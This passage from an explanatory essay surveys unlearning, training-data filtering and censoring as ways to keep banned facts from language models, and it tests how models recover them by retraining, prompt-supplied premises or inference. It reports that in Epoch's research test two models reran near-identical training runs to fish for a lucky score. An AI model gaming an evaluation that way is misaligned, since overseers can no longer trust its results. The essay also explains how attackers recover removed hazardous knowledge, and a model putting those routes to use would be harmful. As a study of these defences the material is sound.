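Similarity of form probably matters most when the forgotten material is repetitive. The questions about authors' names all had nearly the same wording, so gradient ascent could make the answers unlikely by suppressing the stock phrase. Yoon and colleagues rewrote the questions in many styles before unlearning, to force the method to suppress the names themselves. With enough unlearning, training on similar questions no longer brought the names back, and the model couldn't produce them even when the researchers supplied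 the stock phrase. Similarity of form had therefore mattered because the original unlearning suppressed the phrase rather than the names.

### When more thorough unlearning keeps facts away

If forgotten facts return because unlearning only hides them, a more thorough method should stop them from returning. Singh and colleagues propose JensUn, which trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forgotten facts while keeping its other answers close to the original ones. They tested it on 100 real facts from five subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They asked each question in many wordings, and the model failed if it answered any of them correctly. Before unlearning, the model answered 76% of the questions correctly.

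The researchers then retrained the unlearned models, either on unrelated general knowledge or on facts about neighbouring subjects, such as other volcanic eruptions. The table gives the percentage of forgotten questions that each model could answer:

| Unlearning method | Before retraining | After unrelated facts | After neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with training on facts to keep | 2% | 51% | 53% |
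| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn with longer unlearning | 1% | 3% | 3% |

All the models trained on the same new text, so the large differences between them must come mainly from the unlearning. If the facts about neighbouring eruptions implied the forgotten ones, the last model in the table should have been able to infer the forgotten facts too, unless its training to say "No idea" stopped it from stating them. Only about 4% of its answers on neighbouring subjects were refusals or broken repetitions of a refusal, so that training didn't make it refuse indiscriminately.

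In a test similar to Deeb and Roger's, Singh and colleagues retrained the JensUn model on the forgotten facts from two of the five subjects and asked it about the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after a short retraining, 8 after a longer one and 9 after the longest. If those three subjects were typical, 9 correct answers is about a fifth of what the original model knew about them. In a smaller test within one subject, they retrained the model on up to half of the 20 questions about Salem, and it never recovered the answer to more than one of the remaining questions.

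These results are much better than a return of 88%, although the facts and the retraining methods differed. They don't prove the knowledge is gone. The number of correct answers rose with more retraining, and another retraining method might recover more. Singh and colleagues also didn't run this test on a model that had never held the facts, which would show how many correct answers came from guessing or inference. The largest model they tested had 8 billion weights, so we don't know whether the method would work as well on a leading system.

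### How much of this is inference?

Relearning is strong evidence that common unlearning methods erase facts poorly, but so far it is weak evidence that models recover forgotten facts by inference. In the clearest experiments, the forgotten facts didn't follow from the new text. Even a perfect reasoner that had lost Basil's book titles couldn't infer them from reading about one of his other books. When a language model recovers the titles after such reading, the best explanation is that unlearning never completely removed them from its weights.

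Yoon and colleagues' experiment on authors' names counts against closure for the models they tested. The text about Basil's birthplace gave the model a good reason to name him, but the model didn't. Training on questions about strangers was much more effective, even though it gave the model no reason to name him. Inference may have contributed to the return of biological knowledge, but nobody has measured how much.

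Better erasure is possible, since the distilled networks, unlearning in varied wordings and JensUn all resisted retraining much better. But even after perfect erasure, the model can infer the banned fact again if it relearns a missing premise, for instance from Wyatt's birth notice.

None of these experiments isolated that case. To do so, researchers would first have to check that training on sentences about Leeds, or about Anna and Tom, doesn't bring the fact back. They would then supply only the missing premise, that Wyatt's father is Xavier, both to the unlearned model and to one that had never learned the banned fact. If both models named Camila as Wyatt's parent, inference would be the natural explanation. If only the unlearned model did, the erasure probably left some trace of the fact.

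## Does leaving the fact out of training work better than removing it?

Unlike unlearning, data filtering removes unwanted material before the model trains on it. It can also remove the premises from which the model could infer a banned fact. If a developer deletes every document that mentions the Ross family, the model is not trained on the wedding announcement, the birth notice, or any sentence that says Camila is Wyatt's mother.

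A filter that deletes only documents naming both Camila and Wyatt would leave a wedding announcement that names Camila and Xavier, and a birth notice that names only the father and the child, so the model could still learn both premises. As with any other ban, the training text has to lack at least one member of every support set, and it lacks a premise only if the filter catches every document that states it. Suppose a hundred documents mention the wedding and the filter catches 98% of such documents. On average two get through, and if the misses are independent, the chance that none does is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A model may not learn a fact from two mentions, but larger models generally need fewer.

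### Filtering out a subject

In August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on biology related to biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.) One model trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text that had gone through a filter with up to two stages:

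1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous topics. After pruning, the list had 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "phage library". A program searched every training document for these terms and approved any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
2. A much smaller language model, which the researchers had trained to recognise hazardous papers, read the remaining documents and approved those it scored as harmless.

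The strong version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document with two listed terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. The weak version added the second stage in the final phase, which lowered the share removed there to 5.0%. Even using both stages throughout added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

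The word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test collection, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. These are the percentages of questions that the models answered correctly:

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
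| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

For the second row, the researchers don't show the model the four options together. They calculate the probability it assigns to each answer and count the most probable one as its choice. Guessing would score 25% in the first two rows, so filtering reduced hazardous knowledge to about the level of guessing on this test. It did little harm to general knowledge. But the unfiltered model had little knowledge of hazardous biology, so the filter had less to prevent than it would in a leading system.

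When the filtered models could see the answer options, they still scored 9 or 10 points above guessing. They may have inferred some answers from the biology they were allowed to learn, or picked up clues from the wording. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues probably remained. In another experiment, they trained filtered models on deliberately false versions of the hazardous papers, hoping to lower the scores, but the scores often went up. False papers shouldn't teach correct answers, so they suspect the papers' biological vocabulary helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

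### Losing less of the surrounding text

Filtering out whole documents discards text that could have been kept and still misses some of the target material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medicine out of a model while leaving biology in. Their document filter flagged 18% of the training documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Many of the documents it approved also contained scattered medical words, and only about 23% of all documents had no medical words.

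They therefore filtered individual tokens. A classifier marks the medical tokens. It reads the text on both sides of each token because a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computing term. In one version, the model reads the marked tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. The first version keeps the sentences readable, but the model may still learn something about the medical words from seeing them in context.

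Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, this was about a thirtieth of the usual amount after document filtering and less than a seven-thousandth after replacing tokens. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults get botulism, one token-filtered model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other non-medical subjects.

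The filter has to run from the start. In smaller models, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective. Mistakes in the labels also did a lot of harm, and a developer who compensates by removing more text loses more of the permitted subjects.

Another approach lets the model train on everything but confines the unwanted knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of each layer for biology. During training, they treated three kinds of text differently:

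- Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved part.
- Some of the text labelled as other subjects trained the model with the reserved part switched off, so that the model learned to manage without it.
- The remaining text could change the whole network.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. They tested this on a model with 254 million weights and the English Wikipedia, and compared it with two filters. One removed only biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computing an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well on each subject:

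| Subject tested | Biology filtered out | Neighbouring subjects filtered out too | Biology confined and deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Other subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The negative numbers mean that the filtered models did better than the ordinary one, because they used the time saved to train on other subjects. Although the narrow filter looks like the best trade-off on these figures, confinement left considerably less knowledge of biology behind. An ordinary model would reach the narrowly filtered model's level in biology with 5% of its training, and the confined model's level with only 1%.

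Confinement is most useful when the labels are unreliable. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. A filter relying on the same labels would have let all 144 million of those tokens through. After they deleted the reserved part of the model, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it. Once the reserved part had learned some Spanish from the labelled stories, training on the unlabelled ones mostly changed that part too.

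*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion weights, with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. With half the labels missing, a model of 800 million weights with one module removed did as well on that module's subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data. A developer can also leave a module in place for trusted users instead of training a separate model for each group.

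### Which neighbouring facts belong to the ban?

None of these methods checks whether an excluded fact can be inferred from the remaining data. The developers decide in advance which subject to exclude, and premises outside that subject stay in the training data.

O'Brien and colleagues drew their list of filter terms from a collection of papers that experts had assembled for WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. They listed a term only if enough of its appearances in the collection were in hazardous papers. The list therefore includes "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", which are also terms in ordinary medicine. But a document that states a premise in everyday language could pass the filter because it contains none of the listed terms.

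Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in medical exams. It includes virology, human physiology and medical genetics, but leaves out epidemiology, pregnancy and non-medical biochemistry. An article on public health might explain how a disease spreads, and a model could use that to infer something about treating it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier identifies text about medicine, whereas they would like to remove whatever makes a model better at medicine, which may include text that doesn't look medical.

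Shilov and colleagues used an automatic labelling service to give each Wikipedia article a single topic. Confinement makes the boundary between topics less rigid, because biology in an article labelled as medicine can still end up in the reserved part of the network. Their model kept more medicine and chemistry than a model trained with the broad filter, and less biology than one trained with the narrow filter. But what ends up in the reserved part depends on how the network processes the text, so a fact about chemistry might remain in the rest of the network even if a biological conclusion depended on it.

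Biologists can use a measure of relatedness to decide how much data to filter out. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. Their narrowest filter removed only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, and their widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. The widest filter comes closest to banning the premises as well as the facts, since a related protein is good evidence about a viral one.

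The ordinary ban on viral proteins left a lot of such evidence. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well the models' predictions of mutation effects correlated with laboratory results. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered model and by 0.071, about 36% as much, in the model trained without viral proteins. General patterns in other proteins evidently apply to viral proteins too.

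Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no way to cleanly separate a banned ability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily. All these experiments banned whole subjects, so they don't show how well filtering would work for a single fact. To ban only Camila's parenthood, a developer would have to choose which premises to remove and then find every document that states one of them, however it is worded.

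### A model with nothing hidden

Filtered models also provide a control that many relearning experiments lacked. A filtered model was never trained on the material, apart from whatever slipped past the filter, so it has nothing to recover. It must either learn the facts from the new text or infer them.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with an unfiltered one that they had treated by circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. When they trained both kinds of model further on general Wikipedia text, the treated model quickly regained its hazardous knowledge, and the filtered models gained none. The text was the same, so the difference must come from what the models had kept. The treated model had probably held the answers throughout. In principle, it could have inferred them from other biology it had kept, since the filter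 had removed many of those premises from the other models' training data. But general encyclopedia articles are unlikely to have supplied the missing step for so many questions.

Both kinds of model improve if the new text teaches the banned subject directly, but the unlearned ones improve much faster. Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology their models had to read to match a model that had never lost it:

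| How the developers removed biology | Tokens of biology needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out neighbouring subjects too | 92 million |
| Confining and deleting it | 92 million |

Removing the neighbouring subjects as well made little difference to how fast the model learned biology. A model that can read the banned facts has little need to infer them. If this model had been reconstructing much of biology from medicine and chemistry, we would expect a larger gap between the two filters.

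Rathi and Radford found that before retraining, the unlearned model was the worst at predicting medical text, with three times the error of the model trained with placeholders. Most of this error disappeared after only a few steps of retraining. The model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model to catch up with an unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many, perhaps because so many medical words remained in the documents that passed the filter.

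However, slow relearning doesn't prove that a model has nothing left to recover. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) filtered medicine out of the training text and also used gradient ascent at intervals throughout pretraining to suppress medical knowledge. A model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as many tokens to learn medicine as one trained with filtering alone. A model can therefore be slower to learn a subject than one that is merely ignorant of it, because relearning speed depends on how easily the network can learn as well as on what it still holds.

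Filtering delays an attacker who has a copy of the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous papers and reported that they resisted for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as the best methods applied after training. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of such an attack at less than $100, and spent about $80 or less to restore what their largest protein model had missed. Suitable text may be harder to get than computing time. WMDP's papers and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, but an attacker who wanted only one premise, such as the name of Wyatt's father, would need very little text.

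### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A user can also give a filtered model the missing information in the prompt, without changing its weights. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argued that for this reason even perfect removal can't keep a model from using banned knowledge. Unlearning can at best match a model that was never trained on the material, and a user can still supply the material to that model.

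Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a ban on tigers. Suppose a model has learned that a cat is something with certain ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops. If the developer removes the concept of a tiger completely, the model still has the concept of a cat, as well as "big" and "striped", which it needs for zebras. A user can then write that a certain word means a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again under the new name. Shumailov and colleagues make the same point about bombs. A model that has never seen the word "bomb" may still have learned enough chemistry to work out a recipe if someone describes a substance with the right properties.

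They argued this without measuring how often it works. O'Brien and colleagues tested a simple version a year later. They took 1,000 summaries of hazardous biology papers and had another AI model write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the summary. With the summaries in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

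Models that had also undergone circuit breaking resisted answering, even when the text they were given contained the answer. Circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes hazardous text from any source, whereas filtering affects only what the model has stored. But none of the defences worked when the researchers retrained the models on hazardous papers and then supplied the summaries.

One reply to this result is that someone who can put the banned fact in the prompt already has it, so the model tells them nothing new. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about models that search the web, since a person could use the same search tool directly. The reply is convincing for their own test, because anyone with the summary could read the answer in it. A correct response showed that the model could read hazardous text but gave the user little help.

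The reply is much weaker when the user needs to supply only one premise. Suppose a filter has removed every document that mentions Wyatt, but the model has learned from a wedding announcement that Camila's husband is Xavier. A user who has Wyatt's birth notice, but has never heard of Camila, pastes it into the prompt and asks who Wyatt's mother probably is. The model combines the notice with the wedding announcement and answers "Camila", which is the banned fact. In the bomb example the user contributes even less, since a description of the substance they want contains none of the chemistry needed to make it.

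A user may also have all the premises but lack the skill to combine them. If the user knows that the lock's combination is the two prime factors of 8051, they can give the model the number and have it do the arithmetic. Filtering every document about the lock out of the training data wouldn't prevent this, because the model needs only the number and its general knowledge of mathematics.

A broader filter strengthens the reply when the inference is easy. If the developer had also removed the wedding announcement, the user would have had to find both facts about Xavier, and could then have drawn the conclusion without the model. A search tool weakens the reply, because the model can look for the missing premises itself. A person could run the same searches, but would have to know which harmless-looking facts to look for and how they fit together. Circuit breaking probably wouldn't stop the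 model here, because a birth notice doesn't resemble the hazardous text that the method disrupts.

The test by O'Brien and colleagues can't show how often such combinations succeed, because each summary already contained the answer. A better test would use passages that give only one premise and compare models that had learned the other premise with models that hadn't. If only the models that had learned it answered correctly, users would be getting something from the model that they couldn't get from the passage alone.

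## Can a model work out a fact it was never taught?

A filter can delete every sentence that states a fact and still leave hints about it scattered through other documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained language models on such hints alone to test whether the models could put them together. In one task, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on distances between "City 50337" and well-known cities. One document, for example, gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 km. No document identified City 50337, but the model could answer that it was Paris when the researchers asked.

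An exact distance from Sydney places the unknown city on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance is normally enough to choose between them. A perfect reasoner with a map would therefore need about three documents. GPT-3.5 had about 5,000 for each of five unknown cities, and it named the right city 56% of the time. The researchers made the task harder by adding random errors to the distances and using only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer.

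The model could also use what it had worked out. When asked what people eat in City 50337, it gave the correct food an average probability of 57%, even when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris, so it only had to infer which city the label stood for. The closest real case is banning a model from knowing who is behind a pseudonym. If a developer replaces Camila's name with a number throughout the training text but leaves in her street, her employer and the date of her wedding, a model may be able to work out that the number refers to her.

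### Where the models succeeded and failed

The other four tasks hid something more abstract than a city:

| Task | What the training documents contained | What the model could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Results of individual flips | Tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin, but not reliably |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 functions, such as x + 14 | Write correct definitions of most of the simple ones |
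| Mixed functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions with no names | Identify the pair more often than the comparison level, but still poorly |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Give the correct hidden values an average probability of 80% |

The coin task shows most clearly that the models combined evidence from many documents. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models often gave the wrong bias when asked. But the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it assigned, in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4.

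Combining two hidden facts was much harder. When GPT-3.5 had to apply one hidden function to the result of another, it scored only 6% above the comparison level.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents directly in the prompt, without letting GPT-3.5 write out any reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task, and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. They concluded that the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the hidden values during training rather than when someone asked. If so, blocking a step of reasoning when someone asks would be too late to enforce a ban, because the conclusion would already be in the weights.

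In 2024 the researchers doubted that models of the time could do this with hazardous knowledge, which would take far more complex inferences. Their models were also trained on thousands of hints about one subject in a uniform format, whereas ordinary training text has a few hints scattered among millions of irrelevant documents. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on, and both models are now old.

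Facts about a model's own training are a special case. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups the hidden-city result with later evidence that models can describe behaviour they learned from fine-tuning examples. Even if a developer filters out every document about how it trains its models, the training examples remain, and each one is a hint about what the developer wants.

### Combining two facts without writing anything down

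The argument about Camila needs two facts, and a model may have learned each from a different document. A model that can write out its reasoning will identify the wife of Wyatt's father by naming Xavier and then recalling his wife's name. Researchers have also tested whether models can combine facts without writing out the steps, by making them answer immediately.

Famous facts are a poor test because the model may have read the final answer somewhere. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was invented and the other was ordinary knowledge. A model that learned "Xavier was born in Lisbon" from fine-tuning might name his country of birth. But it might fail to connect Wyatt to Camila through Xavier if it had learned how each is related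 to him from fine-tuning.

A likely reason is that transformers, the networks behind most language models, pass a question through a fixed stack of layers, so the network has to find Xavier's name early enough to look up his wife in the remaining layers. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a standard transformer answered almost no two-hop questions if the linking name had never appeared in a two-hop training example. They then built networks that go through the same layers twice and carry the linking name from the first pass to the second. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when the researchers trained them only to predict answers. When the researchers trained them on every token, as is usual for language models, accuracy rose and then fell, although the networks could still recall both facts.

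Ordinary training seems to teach this skill slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models from scratch, and only those with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% accuracy on simple two-hop questions about birth years. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing.

Larger commercial models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse. The questions used facts the models had learned in ordinary training, so the scores don't show how well the models would combine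 two facts about an obscure family.

This weakness offers protection only if the designer forbids written reasoning, and most models are allowed to write out their steps. A model that can take two hops per written step can also reason twice as deep as one that takes a single hop, in the same number of steps.

### Rediscovering a method from a later paper

A model can't have read a paper that appeared after its developer finished collecting training text, so researchers can use such papers to test whether the model can reach a real discovery it hasn't seen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method for training language models in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

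Owen and Bye describe the test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and asked each to invent a better one. Each had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip for its experiments and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch corrected for the method slowing down training and excluded gains that came from outside the task's rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

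Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

Newer models that had probably read the paper in training also failed to match its discovery. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Even when Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, the model's method fell short of the original score. The test therefore measures skill at carrying out research as well as the ability to infer the missing idea, so its low scores make filtering out the paper look more effective than it was.

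We also can't tell from a cut-off date whether the evidence for a discovery was available by then. Suppose we trained a model only on text from before 1950 and asked it for the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick published in 1953. They relied on X-ray measurements that Rosalind Franklin and others made in the early 1950s. If the model failed, we wouldn't know whether it reasoned badly or lacked those measurements.

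### A theorem that followed from what everyone had

Proving the Riemann hypothesis required no new measurements. No document contained a proof before November 2026, so every model's training data excluded it as completely as a perfect filter would have. Levent Alpöge nevertheless obtained a proof using Anthropic's models.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, and they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it depends directly only on Mathlib, a public library of standard mathematics. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, traced the axioms behind the theorem and found only Lean's three standard ones. Two of them set out when propositions and objects count as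 equal, and the third allows picking a member from any non-empty collection.

A support set for the Riemann hypothesis therefore contains only those axioms, some definitions and Lean's built-in rules. A designer who wanted to make the theorem impossible to derive would have to remove something that nearly all of modern mathematics uses. Until November, the only obstacle to deriving it was the difficulty of finding the proof.

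The case is less useful as a guide to secrets that nobody mentions. Mathematicians had discussed the hypothesis since 1859, so the model had a precise statement to prove and could draw on everything they had learned in trying to prove it. Most of them already believed it was true, so a threshold ban on the hypothesis would have failed long before the AI's proof added certainty.

### Weaknesses that had always existed

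Cryptography is a more practical example, because many people would like to keep its weak points secret. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that tests of unreleased models had led researchers at each company, independently, to weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". They don't affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

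The companies have named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work the models did. But Anthropic had published two smaller results in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a scheme for signing digital messages, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected a system in use.

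Filtering could hardly have prevented these discoveries. Nobody could have recognised a document describing the weaknesses before the researchers found them. The discoveries relied on the algorithms' published designs, which engineers need to use the algorithms and cryptographers need to test them. Two companies also found weaknesses separately, so a ban that bound only one of them would have protected little.

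The lock whose combination is the two prime factors of its serial number depends on the same kind of protection, since nobody has proved that there is no fast way to factor. The joint statement shows that an AI can help find weaknesses in mathematics that had survived years of attack, but it gives no reason to think that anyone has found a fast way to factor.

### What better reasoning can't supply

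No improvement in reasoning would let a model deduce Wyatt's birthday if everything it holds is equally compatible with every date. Suppose all 365 dates are equally likely at the start, and let E be everything the model holds. If E would be just as likely whichever day Wyatt was born, then P(E | day) = P(E), and Bayes' theorem gives:

P(day | E) = P(E | day) × P(day) / P(E) = P(day) = 1/365.

Even a perfect reasoner would have only a one in 365 chance of guessing a randomly assigned birthday. Deeb and Roger's retrained model failed to recover birthdays of this kind.

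The hidden city is a different case because the distances would have changed if City 50337 had been Tokyo. The evidence determines how confident a perfect reasoner would be, and a better model can get closer to that confidence but can't justifiably exceed it. A perfect reasoner would always have been certain about the Riemann hypothesis and would have been nearly certain about City 50337, so the 56% score on the city left a stronger model much room to improve.

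With a privacy ban, it is hard to make sure that all the evidence is gone. A list of Wyatt's classmates suggests the year he was born. A message thanking guests for coming to his birthday party "last Saturday" narrows his birthday to a few days. A weak model may fail to use either clue, so a developer who tests the ban on that model could wrongly conclude that no evidence is left.

Engineering facts are harder to classify. A training run is a very long calculation, so whether SDPO improves a given model follows, in principle, from the program, the data and the random choices made along the way. Researchers call the run an experiment because nobody knows a reliable way to predict the result without doing the calculation, but an AI with enough computing time can do it. By contrast, an AI can't work out whether a new drug is safe without a laboratory or someone else's measurements, because no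 computer holds a complete enough description of the human body.

| Banned fact | What a capable model needs beyond general knowledge | Effect of better reasoning on the ban |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem, or the factors of 8051 | Nothing | The ban weakens |
| A flaw in published software or a published cipher | The published design | The ban weakens |
| A better way to train a model | Usually many training runs | The ban weakens if the model can run them |
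| The effect of a new drug | Laboratory or patient data | The ban weakens only as far as existing data allow |
| Camila's parenthood, with both facts about Xavier left in | Nothing more | The ban fails as soon as the model combines them |
| Wyatt's birthday, with no evidence left | A record of the date | None |

### Does the record of discoveries fit?

If this sorting is right, AI should speed up discovery most where the answer follows from material that anyone can read. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, looked for such changes in August 2026, before the Riemann proof. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports the sharpest rise in discoveries of security flaws in software. People reported 6 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library whose code is public, in all of 2025, and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of those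 39.

METR found some acceleration in mathematics but no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient. These included contests to train a small language model quickly, where people have to test each idea by running it.

However, one of the seven is the purely mathematical problem of finding how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers must grow with their size. Laboratory experiments could not help with that, yet people made the most recent improvement METR lists, in 2024. A fact may follow from common knowledge and still be out of reach for years. Strassen's multiplication method was likewise out of reach for the small models that Zhao and colleagues tested.

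METR also warns that people may have spent more on looking for security flaws, and that AI companies may keep improvements in their algorithms secret. So the pattern only weakly supports the sorting.

The ease of checking an answer probably also explains part of it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that AI systems now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check the attack on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version for a few hours and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A model that can easily check its own guesses can work through many bad ones. In Epoch's test, each guess required an expensive training run, and luck could make a useless method look good.

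### Which bans weaken as models improve?

Bans on knowing mathematical facts or flaws in published designs are the most vulnerable to inference, because the premises are either what a useful model has to know or what anyone can give it. A better method of searching for proofs would be enough to make such a ban fail, even without more training data.

Some dangerous facts in biology may follow from textbooks, while others depend on measurements that only a few laboratories have made. Filtering training data keeps those measurements from a model much better than it keeps out conclusions that a skilled biologist could draw without them. A developer who can remove only a limited amount of text would do best to start with results that nobody could have predicted.

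A privacy ban can last indefinitely if the developer removes every trace of the fact, but if traces remain, the ban weakens as models learn to use fainter ones. Maiwald and colleagues saw something similar in protein models trained without viral sequences, where larger models predicted viral proteins better. Filtered text that passes a test with one model may therefore fail with the next, so the developer has to repeat the test whenever it trains a stronger model on the same text.

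## Can the ban be put on inferring or telling instead of knowing?

A strong enough model may infer a fact from whatever training text is left, so a designer might regulate what the AI does with the fact instead of trying to keep it out. The designer could let the AI have all the premises but forbid it to draw the conclusion, tell it to anyone, or act on it.

Database researchers have studied bans on telling since 1983, under the name controlled query evaluation. The database contains the secret, and the aim is to answer users' questions as fully as possible without letting anyone infer the secret from the answers.

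### Two harmless answers

In this theory, a policy lists what users must not be able to infer. Background knowledge is what users know before they ask anything, including general rules. The censor is a program that checks each answer before the user sees it and withholds or alters any that would help reveal a secret. In *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies (Extended Version)*, Cuenca Grau, Kharlamov and colleagues (2015) call a censor optimal if it keeps the secret and no other censor could keep it while giving all the same answers and more.

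*CQE in Description Logics Through Instance Indistinguishability (extended version)* (Cima, Lembo and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a company that wants to hide that a supplier, here called Calder, is working on both Project A and Project B. Everyone knows that any firm on either project is a supplier.

A user asks whether Calder is on Project A, and the censor truthfully says yes. This gives nothing away, because Calder might be on A alone. The user then asks about Project B. A "yes" would have been harmless by itself, but after the earlier answer it would reveal the secret, so the censor answers as if the company had no record of Calder being on B.

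Facts A and B form a support set for the secret, meaning that together they imply it, and the censor can withhold either one. A censor that checked each answer separately would release both, so it needs a log of what it has already told the user. If the user asks about B first, the censor can confirm B and hide A.

| Censor | Is Calder on A? | Is Calder on B? | Is Calder a supplier? | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
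| Hides A | No record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hides B | Yes | No record | Yes | Yes |
| Hides both | No record | No record | Yes | No |

The policy gives no reason to hide A rather than B. To avoid an arbitrary choice, a designer can have the system give only the answers that every optimal censor would allow, a strategy that AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* (2024) explains. In this example, the system would confirm only that Calder is a supplier.

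### When a refusal gives the secret away

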